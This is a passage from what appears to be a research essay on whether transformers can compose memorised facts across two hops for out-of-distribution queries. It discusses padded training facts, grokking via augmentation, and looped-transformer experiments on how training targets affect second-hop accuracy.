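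This comparison isn't conclusive, because held-out people never served as bridge entities and the models were also fine-tuned. A closer test would add sentences such as "Somebody's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" for both groups, without revealing whose friend she is. If padding works for the reason Venuto and Venuto suggest, these sentences should help the model use facts about held-out people as second hops.

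*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) also uses data augmentation to induce grokking, on questions based on real-world facts. But it adds inferred facts as well as atomic ones, to raise the ratio φ, so it does not test whether a model can compose facts that the training data never combine.

### What the architecture still determines

Performance on ID queries had already shown that standard transformers can store facts for both hops. The incentive argument of Wang and colleagues explains why training on isolated OOD facts does not lead to a second copy of those facts, but it leaves open whether other training data could. The result of Venuto and Venuto is therefore consistent with that argument. If it holds up, it refutes the stronger claim that OOD composition needs a mechanism for sharing memory between layers.

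The architecture would still determine what the training data must contain. The standard model composed OOD facts only after seeing them in two layouts, one of which matches the second half of a chain. A padded fact is in effect a two-hop query with a blank first hop. It doesn't include how Oskar is related to Ines, but it gives the model practice in answering "Leeds" at the right position. Several looped models learned to compose OOD facts without this practice.

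Experiments by Zhang and Chen show separately how much the architecture and the training targets can matter. Their looped transformer, Baton, finds the bridge entity in its first pass and feeds it to the second as a token embedding in a separate slot. When trained only to predict answers, the most reliable version answered 99% of OOD queries correctly at the end of training. When Zhang and Chen replaced the embedding with a hidden state but kept the training data and targets the same, OOD accuracy was only 2%, although the model still identified the correct bridge entity in at least 99.9% of cases.

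They then kept the successful architecture and trained it to predict every token, as language models do. OOD accuracy peaked at 78% on average over six runs and fell to 49% by the end of training, with final values between 14% and 86%. The model still recalled the single facts perfectly and usually found the bridge entity, so the decline occurred in the second hop.

To find the cause, Zhang and Chen replaced the unpredictable next tokens in the training targets with idealized probabilities. Final OOD accuracy then averaged 58%. When they also removed all targets before the answer in two-hop sentences, accuracy stayed at 99–100% in all six runs. When they instead removed the corresponding targets from single-fact sentences, accuracy fell to 41%. Learning to predict the wording of two-hop sentences can therefore interfere with composition, even in an architecture designed to compose facts.

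These experiments did not use padded facts. Venuto and Venuto excluded the filler from the training loss, but an ordinary language model would have to predict whatever words took its place. A test of padding under next-token training would need to continue well past the first rise in OOD accuracy, because some of the gain in Baton was temporary.
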